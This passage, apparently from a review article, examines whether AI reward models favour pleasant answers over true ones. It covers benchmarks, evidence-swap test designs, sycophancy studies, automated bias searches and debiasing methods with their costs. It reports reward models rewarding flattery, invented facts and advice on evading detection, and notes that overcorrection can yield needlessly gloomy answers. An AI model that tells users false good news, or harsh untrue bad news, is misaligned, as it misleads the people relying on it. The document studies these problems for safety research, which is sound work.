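Developers can test a reward model before training on its scores, but, as the toy score showed, high overall accuracy can hide a valence bias. Suppose the pleasant answer is true for 80% of a benchmark's questions. A scorer that always picks the pleasant answer will get 80%, and so will a scorer that checks the facts but gets one question in five wrong. Only the second can pick the correct answer when a café owner's plan is going to lose money.

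### What an accuracy score can hide

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on factual accuracy with 475 questions from real chatbot users. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some answers came from models instructed to make subtle errors. Two LLMs separately judged the accuracy of each answer, and the researchers used a label only if both agreed.

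Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best overall result, scored 84.6% on these questions, getting about 73 wrong. The benchmark doesn't record whether the true answer was good or bad news. If it was bad news in 10% of the questions, or about 48, the model could have got them all wrong and still had this score. The labels may have a related weakness, because two LLMs that were both biased towards good news could give the same wrong label.

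*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, dealt with a similar problem for style. The researchers collected correct and incorrect answers from GPT-4o, then had it write each one in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. They compared every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one, then sorted the nine results into three groups and averaged each group.

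| Model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model was 70.1% accurate overall but did worse than guessing when the incorrect answer looked better. In those cases, it scored 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on programming, where errors are harder to spot. A different reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which is wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

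SOLAR, a chat model used as a scorer, had the opposite bias. It did best when the incorrect answer had the richer style, probably because it gave plain answers higher scores whether or not they were right. If the researchers had tested only those cases, SOLAR would have ranked first among the 20 models in their main table. A test of valence made up only of conflict pairs would have the same flaw, since a scorer that simply rated gloomy answers higher would get a perfect score. The test also needs questions where the false answer is the gloomy one.

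Newer results suggest that style is still a problem for some open reward models. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five small ones, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons. The models' accuracy ranged from 45% to 60%. RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it doesn't measure valence bias, but a test of valence could report its results in the same way.

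### Changing the evidence and keeping the answers

An experimenter can turn the café question into a test of valence by swapping two numbers in the prompt. In one version, the owner expects monthly sales of £23,000 and costs of £18,000. In the other, she expects sales of £18,000 and costs of £23,000. The reward model scores the same two answers for each version, "On these figures, the café will make £5,000 a month" and "On these figures, the café will lose £5,000 a month."

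Call the healthy figures $x_1$, the unhealthy figures $x_2$, the pleasant answer $y_+$ and the unpleasant one $y_-$. The pleasant answer's lead in each case is

$$D_1 = r(x_1, y_+) - r(x_1, y_-), \qquad D_2 = r(x_2, y_+) - r(x_2, y_-)$$

A good reward model should make $D_1$ positive and $D_2$ negative. The two leads also give separate measures of valence bias, $B$, and correctness sensitivity, $S$:

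$$B = \frac{D_1 + D_2}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{D_1 - D_2}{2}$$

The bias $B$ is the part of the lead that stays the same when the evidence changes, and the sensitivity $S$ is the part that changes sign. Since $D_1 = B + S$ and $D_2 = B - S$, the reward model is right both times only if $S > |B|$. In the toy score, $S = a$ and $B = 2b$.

The table shows four imaginary reward models.

| Reward model | D₁ | D₂ | Bias | Sensitivity | Right about the profit | Right about the loss |
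|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strongly favours good news | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | yes | no |
| mildly favours good news | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| strongly favours bad news | −0.5 | −3.5 | −2 | 1.5 | no | yes |
| ignores the figures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | yes | no |

The models in the top and bottom rows give the same verdicts, so counting right and wrong verdicts would not distinguish them. The top model responds to the owner's figures, but its bias is too strong for them to change the result. The bottom model doesn't use the figures at all.

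This design avoids some problems of the earlier studies. Nobody rewrites the answers, so there are no side effects of the kind RATE was built to cancel. If a reward model gives lower scores to every answer after a gloomy prompt, the shift cancels out because each lead compares two answers to the same prompt. Such shifts made it difficult to compare scores for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever".

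The bias $B$ can still include a fixed preference for one of the two sentences that has nothing to do with valence, for example because "make" is a more common word than "lose". Experimenters can reduce this problem by using many wordings, including some in which the pleasant answer contains the negative word, such as "the café won't lose money". They can also run the same test on neutral facts, such as whether a box holds more red counters or blue ones, to see how large $B$ gets when neither answer is good news.

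Unequal difficulty can also look like bias. If the sensitivity is $a_1$ for the healthy figures and $a_2$ for the unhealthy ones, then

$$B = 2b + \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2}$$

A reward model with no valence bias would get $B = 0.5$ if $a_1$ were 2 and $a_2$ were 1. Using the same two numbers in both prompts keeps the arithmetic about equally hard. The evidence should also settle the question. If it were ambiguous, a reward model could reasonably lean towards a loss because many new cafés fail, which would lower $B$.

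Reward models score on different scales, so comparing them requires dividing the size of $B$ by $S$. When $S$ is positive, a ratio above 1 means the model gets one of the two cases wrong.

### Published tests with fixed answers

The closest published test for reward models changes what the user wants instead of the facts. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers, along with two contexts that each favor a different answer. For example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, which is better for a nutrition class, and the other covers economics, which is better for a business competition.

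Without any context, the scorers' accuracy was close to 50%, as it should be. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, chose correctly 88% of the time when the prompt stated which features mattered and 77% when the prompt only described the student's situation. People reached 97% and 95%, respectively, on small samples. These are accuracies for each context separately, so they don't measure how often a model was right in both.

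Pitis and colleagues also took ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction that the user wanted bad examples, so that the worse answer should win. UltraRM's preferences hardly changed. It agreed with the original human choices 77% of the time without the instruction and 72% with it, while GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72% to 39%.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, ran a newer test of this kind on 24 scorers. They wrote four answers to each question in different styles, then a separate prompt to suit each answer. For a definition of armed robbery, one prompt asks for precise legal wording and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The best reward model ranked the intended answer first only about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of these choices are matters of taste, so the result doesn't show that reward models would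 do as badly when the prompt contains the facts.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing the facts in *Judging Against the Reference*, a test of LLM judges. They gave each judge a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then swapped the reference for a false one, for example replacing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football. The judge graded the same two candidates against both references, one candidate matching the original and the other matching the false one.

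Swapping the reference reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A judge that rejected both candidates would score 50%, and accuracy fell most when the judge should have accepted the candidate matching the swapped reference. When the swapped reference agreed with the judge's prior beliefs, accuracy barely fell.

This bias favors answers that match the judge's own knowledge, not pleasant answers, but it affects how to design a test of valence. If an experimenter changed well-known facts, such as the death toll of a famous disaster, a reward model might still score the real figure higher, which would look like a preference for good or bad news. Using invented people with invented accounts or medical results avoids this problem because the model's training data contains nothing about them.

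To check a reward model with low sensitivity, *Poolwise* (2026) scores the same response under its original prompt, a generic instruction, unrelated prompts, similar prompts and rewordings of the original. If the café answers scored about the same after an unrelated prompt, the model's scores would depend little on the question, and its low sensitivity wouldn't be specific to bad news.

### Why adding two probabilities doesn't measure optimism

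A recent study of ordinary language models tried to measure a bias towards good outcomes directly. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail. The scenarios included exams, business projects and health. If $s^+$ is the percentage given for success and $s^-$ the percentage given for failure, their measure is

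$$\text{Skew} = s^+ - (100 - s^-)$$

A model counts as optimistic if this value is positive. Fourteen of the models were optimistic, with values from 4.2 to 16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

The formula doesn't measure optimism, however, because it gives the same result if success and failure trade places. It is just the sum of the two percentages minus 100. Suppose the true chance of success is $p$. Suppose also that optimism adds $o$ to the estimate for success and takes $o$ from the estimate for failure, and that a model adds $k$ to whatever outcome the question mentions. Then

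$$s^+ = p + o + k, \qquad s^- = 100 - p - o + k$$

and Skew is $2k$. The optimism cancels out. A model that gives a 60% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure would count as optimistic, although it treats the two alike. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and the formula would class it as pessimistic.

Cho and Koshiyama also propose comparing the average estimate for each outcome with 50%. That could reveal optimism if the true chances of success averaged 50%, but nobody knows whether they do in these invented scenarios. The study shows that, for most of the models, the estimated probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to more than 100%. When the prompt stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it correctly.

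An experimenter could fix the measure by writing one scenario that favours success and another that favours failure equally strongly, such as the café with its two figures swapped and the same uncertainty about both. The estimate would then be $q + o + k$ for success in the first scenario and $q - o + k$ for failure in the second. Their difference is $2o$, so the tendency to favour the outcome in the question ($k$) cancels out instead of the optimism ($o$).

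### Adding the user's hopes

The evidence swap alone doesn't separate valence from agreement with the user. In the version of the toy score with an agreement term, a hopeful user adds $2s$ to both of the pleasant answer's leads and a gloomy user subtracts $2s$ from both. The measured bias is therefore

$$B = \begin{cases} 2b + 2s & \text{hopeful user} \\ 2b & \text{user with no stated view} \\ 2b - 2s & \text{gloomy user} \end{cases}$$

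With $a = 1.5$, $b = 0.5$ and $s = 0.5$, the results are as follows.

| User | D₁ | D₂ | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopeful | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| no stated view | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| gloomy | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

This reward model would seem unbiased if the test used only the gloomy user, and would look just like the one that strongly favours good news if it used only the hopeful user, although half of its measured bias comes from agreement. Even the middle row may include some agreement, because most people who ask about their own café want it to succeed. Having an accountant ask about a client's figures would make that less likely.

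Several sycophancy tests from 2026 already use both sides of a disagreement. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) presents language models with 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash dinner dishes straight away or leave them to soak. Each dispute has two accounts based on the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The researchers swapped which account belonged to "me" and which to "them", and which came first. They compared a model's support for a position when the user held it with its support when the other party did. The average of the two measures how much the model favors the position itself, and half the difference measures how much it sides with the user.

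*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* shows what a test can miss when it covers only one side of each topic. The study tested a way to reduce agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. The vector was the model's average activation when it disagreed with users minus its average when it agreed. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, but it also fell by 20% for true statements, such as "the Earth is round". The model had rarely agreed with the corresponding false statements, so testing only those would not have revealed the harm.

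The tests in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and SycoDrift include only users whose claims are wrong or doubtful, so they can detect too much agreement but not too little. Fein and colleagues also included users who were right. Combining their approach with the evidence swap would only require adding a hopeful or gloomy sentence to each prompt.

### Tone, length and hedging

An honest report of a loss often includes sympathy, an explanation and some caution, while a false promise of profit can be short and confident. The two answers in a test should therefore have about the same length and amount of hedging. Matching the hedging is especially important because reward models tend to penalise it. If only the answer reporting the loss contained "probably", the measured valence bias would include the penalty for that word.

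Tone needs to vary separately from the facts. An experimenter can write a warm and a plain version of each answer, then score all four with both sets of figures and all three kinds of user, which gives 24 scores per question. A model that fails only when the true answer is plain and the false one is warm is reacting to tone. If it also fails when both are equally warm, tone can't be the whole explanation.

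This crosses tone with facts, much as Cho, Li and Leshinskaya crossed morality with grammar. Unlike JudgeBiasBench, it also puts warm wording on the better answer, though the warm answers should not endorse false hope. *FIGS* (2026) similarly measures, in conversations with several turns, whether a model acknowledges a user's concern separately from whether it endorses an unsupported claim. "I can see how much work you've put into this" is compatible with a loss, but "You should be confident about opening" may not be.

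The test also needs a reliable answer key. A program can easily check arithmetic. For medical questions, the prompt could include a test result and state what it means, so that labels don't depend on another language model's judgement. The experimenter should report the result for each combination of evidence, tone and user, since an overall average could hide the same failures that an ordinary benchmark does.

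The table compares the existing tests by what they keep the same.

| Test | What it tested | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | reward models and LLM judges | the question | accuracy, along with any other differences between answers |
| RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | reward models | the question and the model that wrote the answers | accuracy, length and formatting |
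| Pitis and colleagues | reward models and LLM judges | both answers | what the user wants |
| Zhou and Li | reward models and LLM judges | all four answers | the style the user wants |
| Lee and colleagues | LLM judges | both candidate answers | the reference answer |
| *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* | one language model | the topic | the side the user takes |
| Cho and Koshiyama | language models | the scenario | whether the question mentions success or failure |

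None of these tests keeps both answers the same while changing whether the truth is good or bad news for the user. These studies used the parts of such a test, but for other purposes.

### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests require someone to suspect a particular bias first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) introduces a method that uses language models to search for biases nobody has named. The paper applies it to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model overall on RewardBench 2.

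The researchers wrote 20 topics, ranging from Python programming to medical advice, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Other models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. An LLM then looked for features more common in the high-scoring answers, such as "contains spelling errors". To test a feature $A$, the researchers had another LLM add it to existing answers with minimal edits and measured the average change in reward, $R(A)$.

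Claude Sonnet 4.5 also compared the two versions, and $J(A)$ was the share of comparisons in which it preferred the one with the feature. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model favored it and Claude did not ($R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$). Each round, the search kept the most promising features and used an LLM to generate variations on them. The researchers then checked the remaining features on new prompts, using three different models to make the edits.

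The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics, and ten passed the final test. The table gives some of them.

| What the user asked about | What raised the score |
|---|---|
| political events or figures | three spaces between words |
| an event that never happened | a quotation from a named official, with no source |
| confirmation of a conspiracy theory | saying that vigilance shows responsible scepticism |
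| help with unethical behaviour | common mistakes that get people caught |
| the model's own consciousness | claiming to learn continuously |

The search can find effects that few people would have thought to test, such as that of extra spaces. It began with the idea that typing errors raised the score, which was wrong. It then tried repeated words, which lowered the score even more, and then extra spaces, which raised it.

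The uncited quotations led Wang and colleagues to test for a more general feature, specific false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 on average, and a lead of that size corresponds to a 93% chance of winning in the Bradley–Terry model. Claude preferred the version with the false details only 16% of the time. So a reward model that got 84.6% on a factuality benchmark could still strongly favour made-up facts on one kind of question.

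The researchers also measured how several known formatting features affect the score. On a broad set of prompts, adding emoji lowered it by 2.20 and adding exclamation marks lowered it by 1.02. This is some evidence that the reward model doesn't give higher scores for every sign of a cheerful tone, although emoji and exclamation marks can also look unprofessional.

Some of the biases are debatable. One is suggesting a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing the user distress, which many people would consider good advice. The researchers used Claude's preferences in place of human ones and removed candidates they didn't think people would object to, but they did not run a study with human raters.

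The search did not find a preference for good news. It confirmed no biases in the topics where such a preference might be expected, such as medical advice, emotional support and criticism of the user's writing. This is only weak evidence that the preference is absent, because the method would easily miss it. The method can't find a bias that Claude shares, because it discards any feature that Claude also prefers. It also favours small edits that leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and changing bad news to good news usually changes the main claim. In tests with artificial biases, it was less likely to propose features that were very rare or very common in the sampled answers. If those answers rarely gave users false good news, the search would have had few examples to learn from.

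A search for valence bias could use pairs of prompts with swapped evidence, with the answer key in place of Claude's verdict. It could then look for topics and wordings where the reward model still prefers the pleasant answer when the evidence is against it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) could help interpret the results. It trains a language model to name possible reasons for a reward model's preference, including shortcuts such as confidence and validation of the user, and asks for reasons specific enough to test with a small edit.

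## Ways to reduce the effect, and what they cost

A developer who finds a valence bias could change the reward model's training data, correct its scores, or score accuracy and manner separately. Researchers have tried versions of all three on related biases such as flattery, emotional wording and length, often with good results, but they didn't test whether these remedies change how a reward model scores good and bad news. Most of the remedies, if overdone, can also make the reward model give higher scores to gloomy or harsh answers.

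### Adding comparisons in which the bias loses

If a reward model learned a bias from its training comparisons, new comparisons might remove it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this for five features. The researchers searched Skywork's preference data for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, then trained the reward model on the new pair, with the rewritten answer still marked as rejected.

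The researchers measured the effect by showing people 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with one answer in each pair having more of the feature than the other. They then counted how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of three raters.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| vagueness | −22.8 |
| jargon | −17.1 |
| length | −3.4 |
| sycophancy | +3.8 |
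| list formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a difference of only about four pairs in 100. A plausible reason is that the reward models already chose the sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training pushed them further in the same direction.

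Whether this counts as harm depends on what the reward model is meant to reward. The measure counts people's choices as correct, so a reward model that scores flattery lower than people do gets a worse result. Likewise, if raters disliked bad news and a developer removed that bias from the reward model, its scores would match their choices less often. A developer therefore needs to judge the remedy against an answer key rather than raters' choices.

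Zhou and colleagues used training examples closer to a conflict pair. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that looked plausible, contained subtle errors and displayed one of the biasing features, such as emotional wording. They also had GPT-4o check that the original answer was still better, and this check removed 11.9% of the new examples. They then trained the reward model to score the good answer above the ordinary rejected answer and all the new ones at once.

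On JudgeBiasBench, this cut the share of correct verdicts that a biasing feature could reverse from 33.3% to 12.2% in a reward model built on Qwen, and from 31.2% to 9.3% in one built on Llama. Most of the improvement came from the new examples, since adding them to ordinary training reduced the Qwen figure to 14.4%. These figures are averages over nine biases. Emotional wording makes up only 13% of the test pairs and was among the weaker biases in existing reward models, so the averages are poor evidence of how much its effect fell.

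Accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 79.8% to 77.2% for the Llama model and from 77.0% to 75.5% for the Qwen model. Both models also lost between 2 and 4 points on JudgeBench, a separate test of judges, but gained slightly on RM-Bench.

A less obvious cost appears when we compare accuracy before and after the biasing features go in.

| Llama reward model | Original pairs | Pairs with a biasing feature |
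|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| training with the extra wrong answers | 77.2% | 83.7% |

A reward model that ignored the features should do about equally well on both kinds of pair. This one did better when the features were present, probably because it had learned to treat many of them as signs of a worse answer. This helps on JudgeBiasBench, where rewrites add features such as length or emotional wording only to the worse answer. Elsewhere, it could lead the model to wrongly mark down a true answer for being cheerful.

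The toy score shows how the same thing could happen with valence. Suppose a developer adds only conflict pairs, and the true, unpleasant answer wins 90% of them. The true answer's lead in such a pair is $a - 2b$, so the best fit requires

$$a - 2b = \ln(90/10) \approx 2.2$$

A reward model can satisfy this by rewarding only correctness ($a = 2.2$, $b = 0$) or only bad news ($a = 0$, $b = -1.1$). In the second case, a true report of a profit would have only a 10% chance of beating a false report of a loss. The rest of the training data would probably rule out such an extreme solution, but might not rule out a milder one. The developer can prevent the problem by adding equally many pairs in which the truth is pleasant. If the true answer also wins 90% of those, then $a + 2b = 2.2$ as well, and the only solution is $a = 2.2$, $b = 0$.

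### Subtracting a penalty from the score

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its output. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They trained the probe to recognise sycophantic answers from the reward model's activations, then subtracted its output $S$ from the reward $R$:

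$$\hat{R}(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with its answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did among answers to the same prompt.

The probe needed only about 400 training examples, but when trained on opinion questions alone, it learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. The researchers therefore added questions with right answers, and on these they counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

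They tested the penalty on comments about poems, using Sharma and colleagues' method, in which the user says they like or dislike the poem. A language model wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the reward model picked one. As the number of comments to choose from grew, UltraRM's picks became more sycophantic under its original scores but less sycophantic with the penalty. A second reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. The paper leaves for later work whether the penalty harms other qualities of the answers, and warns that probes can be unreliable outside the situations they were trained on.

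This probe would probably do little about a valence bias. Its training examples included harsh comments labelled as sycophantic because the user disliked the poem, so it should respond to agreement whether the comment is pleasant or not. A probe for valence would need its own examples, and the designers would have to check what it had learned. Papadatos and Freedman ran into this difficulty by accident. When they asked a small Llama 2 model whether short film reviews were negative or positive, it was usually right about the positive ones and often wrong about the negative ones. They ruled out a preference for the pleasant answer, the apparent explanation, by swapping the order of the two options.

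Two newer methods change the reward model internally without retraining all of it. One of them, BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, edits only the final layer, which turns the model's activations into a score. It finds the direction in the activations associated with an attribute and weakens its influence on the score. For each new dataset, it selects the edits that seem most relevant, without needing labels for which answers are better. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, 18.0 on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench.

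Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies on the edited scores. For one, Llama 3.2 3B, training on the original reward model raised sycophancy, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, from 0.06 to 0.11, while training on the edited one lowered it to 0.03. The quality ratings were nearly identical. The method covers seven attributes, including sycophancy, confidence and hedging, but not valence. Weakening the reward for confidence could still help honest answers that report bad news with some caution.

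In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified the individual neurons whose activity most closely followed five features of format, including length and exclamation marks. They fixed each neuron at its median value whenever the reward model scored an answer, and used the adjusted reward models to choose training examples for language models. Three of the four resulting models did better on TruthfulQA, but by at most one percentage point, and the fourth did slightly worse. This is only weak evidence that removing a bias towards format makes answers more truthful.

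### Building the score from named criteria

A single score hides what it rewards. *From Constitutions to Control* replaces it with a weighted sum of many separate grades, so that a developer can see each weight and change it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. If $\phi$ is the list of grades for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is the list of weights, the reward is

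$$r(x, y) = \beta^{\top} \phi(x, y)$$

The researchers set the starting weights by giving a language model the full constitution, asking it to rank several answers to each prompt, and fitting the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS and close to zero for Qwen, but positive for Gemma. The fitted weights describe the choices a model made after reading the constitution, and Gemma's choices favoured sycophantic answers despite the instructions. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned this preference without anyone noticing, but here the positive weight made it visible.

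To correct it, the researchers first needed a good measure of sycophancy. Their original criterion looked for features such as praise, which may be deserved. They replaced it with a comparison. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a fresh answer from the same model, and checked whether the original answer had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. It also checked for movement in the opposite direction, which the paper calls "performative independence". The new reward penalised both:

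$$r' = r_0 - \beta_{\text{syc}}\, \sigma\, (g_{\text{towards}} + g_{\text{away}})$$

where $r_0$ is the original reward, the two grades $g$ measure the movement in each direction, and $\sigma$ puts the penalty on the same scale as the reward.

The researchers had five pieces of feedback for each of 1,000 poems and mathematics solutions, one written to justify each rating from 1 to 5. For each text, they picked the feedback with the highest reward and trained the model to imitate it. They then asked the model to rate new texts that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured the gap between the two ratings of the same text. A model that gave a poem 4 when the user liked it and 2 when the user disliked it would have a gap of 2 points. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the average gap in all three models, and the effect carried over to written arguments, which the researchers had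 left out of training. Some of the gap remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because of grading errors.

A small gap doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, since a model that gave every poem 3 out of 5 would have no gap. The comparison would also miss most valence bias. A chatbot that told every café owner her plan would make money would give the same answer after the grader removed her opinion. A criterion for valence would have to compare the answer with her figures.

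Named criteria may still limit a valence bias in another way. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered job recommendations in the preference data so that they increasingly followed gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policies trained on their choices. The model built from criteria passed on much less of it, because its discrimination criterion measured the difference in treatment between men and women but not which of them benefited. Similarly, a reward model with no criterion for pleasantness would have less opportunity to learn that raters prefer good news. It could still learn this indirectly if good news usually scored higher on another criterion, such as warmth.

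This approach requires much more computation than producing a single score. Gemma alone produced about 2.35 million grades, and each check for sycophancy needed an extra answer. Some of the trained models also did worse than the originals on tests of knowledge and instruction following. The grades came from the same language models the researchers were training, so a model that tends to misjudge unwelcome facts might make the same mistake when grading accuracy.

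### Scoring truth and manner separately

Another option is to let one scorer check the facts against a reference, such as a calculation or a test result, and a second scorer rate only the manner. Suppose $t$ is 1 when the facts are right and 0 when they are wrong, and $m$ rates tact and clarity from 0 to 1. The total could be

$$r = 2t + m$$

A kind report of the café's loss might then score 2.9, a curt one 2.2 and a charming promise of profit 0.9. Correct facts add 2 points and manner adds at most 1, so manner can decide between two true answers but can never raise a false answer above a true one.

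The factual check has to cover omissions too, because a manner scorer might give a high score to an answer that never mentioned the £5,000 loss. The reference should list what the answer must include as well as what it must not contradict. The scorer also has to use the reference. When Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with false ones, GPT-4o often failed to use them. Many questions, however, have no reference.

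A developer might train the factual scorer on a large collection of true and false statements, but the scorer may still respond to things other than truth. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several truthfulness datasets and then used them to score political statements. The models tended to give higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. Publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences had a similar slant, which was larger in larger models.

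The training data seems an unlikely source of the slant. According to MIT News' *Study*, an article about the research, the statements had little or no political content. Typical examples are that the British Museum is in London (true) and that the Danube is the longest river in Africa (false). The slant was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weakest or even reversed on taxes and the death penalty, so the models weren't simply adding a fixed bonus for left-wing views. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who wasn't involved in the research, suggested that language models store different properties in entangled ways, so that training on one can bring out another. That would fit the overlap between morality and grammar that Cho and colleagues found inside language models, but it remains a hypothesis.

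Many of the political statements are opinions about policy, which a scorer trained on facts has no sound basis for rating. It must still return a number, and anything else it associates with truth can affect that number. The statements may also differ in more than politics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require paid family leave "to support working parents", while the right-leaning one is that employers should decide. The first sounds kinder, and a preference for kind-sounding statements could produce part of the slant. There are too few published examples to tell whether it does. Either way, training only on true and false statements does not guarantee a scorer that responds only to truth, so a developer would still need to test it with good and bad news.

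### Overcorrection

A penalty on pleasantness treats true good news and false good news alike. In the toy score, subtracting $\lambda v$ changes the weight on valence from $b$ to $b - \lambda$:

$$r = a \cdot c + (b - \lambda)\, v$$

With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.5$, the true answer's chance of winning changes as follows.

| Penalty λ | True answer is bad news | True answer is good news |
|---|---|---|
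| 0 | 62% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 92% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 38% |

A penalty of 0.5 removes the bias exactly. A penalty of 1 replaces it with an equally strong bias towards bad news, and at 1.5 a café owner with healthy finances would probably hear that her business was going to fail. A developer who tested only conflict pairs would see the figures in the middle column rise with the penalty and might conclude that the largest penalty was best.

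Shinoda and colleagues made a very similar measurement for length by applying two existing corrections to FsfairX, a reward model that favours long answers. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. The other estimates how much of the score varies with length and removes that part. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench when the correct answer has the richer style, when the incorrect answer does, and overall. The overall figure also includes pairs of answers in the same style.

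| Correction to FsfairX | Correct answer is richer | Incorrect answer is richer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| estimated effect of length removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Shinoda and colleagues' method | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Removing the estimated effect of length turned the reward model's bias towards the richer style into a bias against it, without changing overall accuracy. The method by Shinoda and colleagues avoided this overcorrection but corrected very little in this reward model. It did slightly better on a second one, raising accuracy on the hardest pairs from 45.7% to 47.6%. The overcorrection also affected language models trained on the scores. Gemma 2's answers averaged 1,323 characters before this training and 1,194 after training with the fixed penalty on the second reward model, a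 larger drop than correcting the original bias towards length would justify.

To choose a penalty for valence, a developer could use the test with swapped evidence, which gives a bias $B$ of $2b$ when the user has expressed no view. If the measured bias were 1, the penalty would be 0.5. But the right penalty may vary by subject. If $b$ were 1 for medical answers and 0 for answers about tax, a penalty of 0.5 everywhere would give true bad news about health only a 62% chance of winning, and would lower the chance for true good news about tax to 62%. BiasReducer found that choosing edits for each dataset worked better than applying the same edit to all of them, which suggests that such differences are common, at least for style.

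Penalising a warm tone carries a different risk, which is that answers could become needlessly unpleasant. They needn't become less accurate, judging by the cold models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. But a user who has just learned that a tumour has spread gains nothing from a blunter sentence when a gentle one would state the facts just as clearly.

Anthropic's separate measure of "wet blanket" responses, described earlier, can detect some of this in a finished chatbot. The reward's penalty for moving away from the user's view has a similar purpose. Without it, a model could lower its sycophancy grade by criticising whatever the user liked. Neither safeguard would reliably detect unwarranted pessimism towards a user who hasn't stated a view.

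### The developers' written standards

Developers' published standards for their models help define what a correction should aim for. Under Anthropic's constitution and the version of OpenAI's Model Spec described earlier, a chatbot may comfort the café owner, praise her effort and suggest ways to cut her costs, as long as it also tells her that she will lose £5,000 a month. Neither document gives a reason to penalise warmth or good news that is true.

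To turn such standards into a reward, *From Constitutions to Control* grades excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback separately instead of placing them at opposite ends of one scale. On a single scale, a reply that mocked the café's menu and assured the owner that her finances were sound could get a middling score and look balanced, whereas with separate grades it would lose points for both faults.
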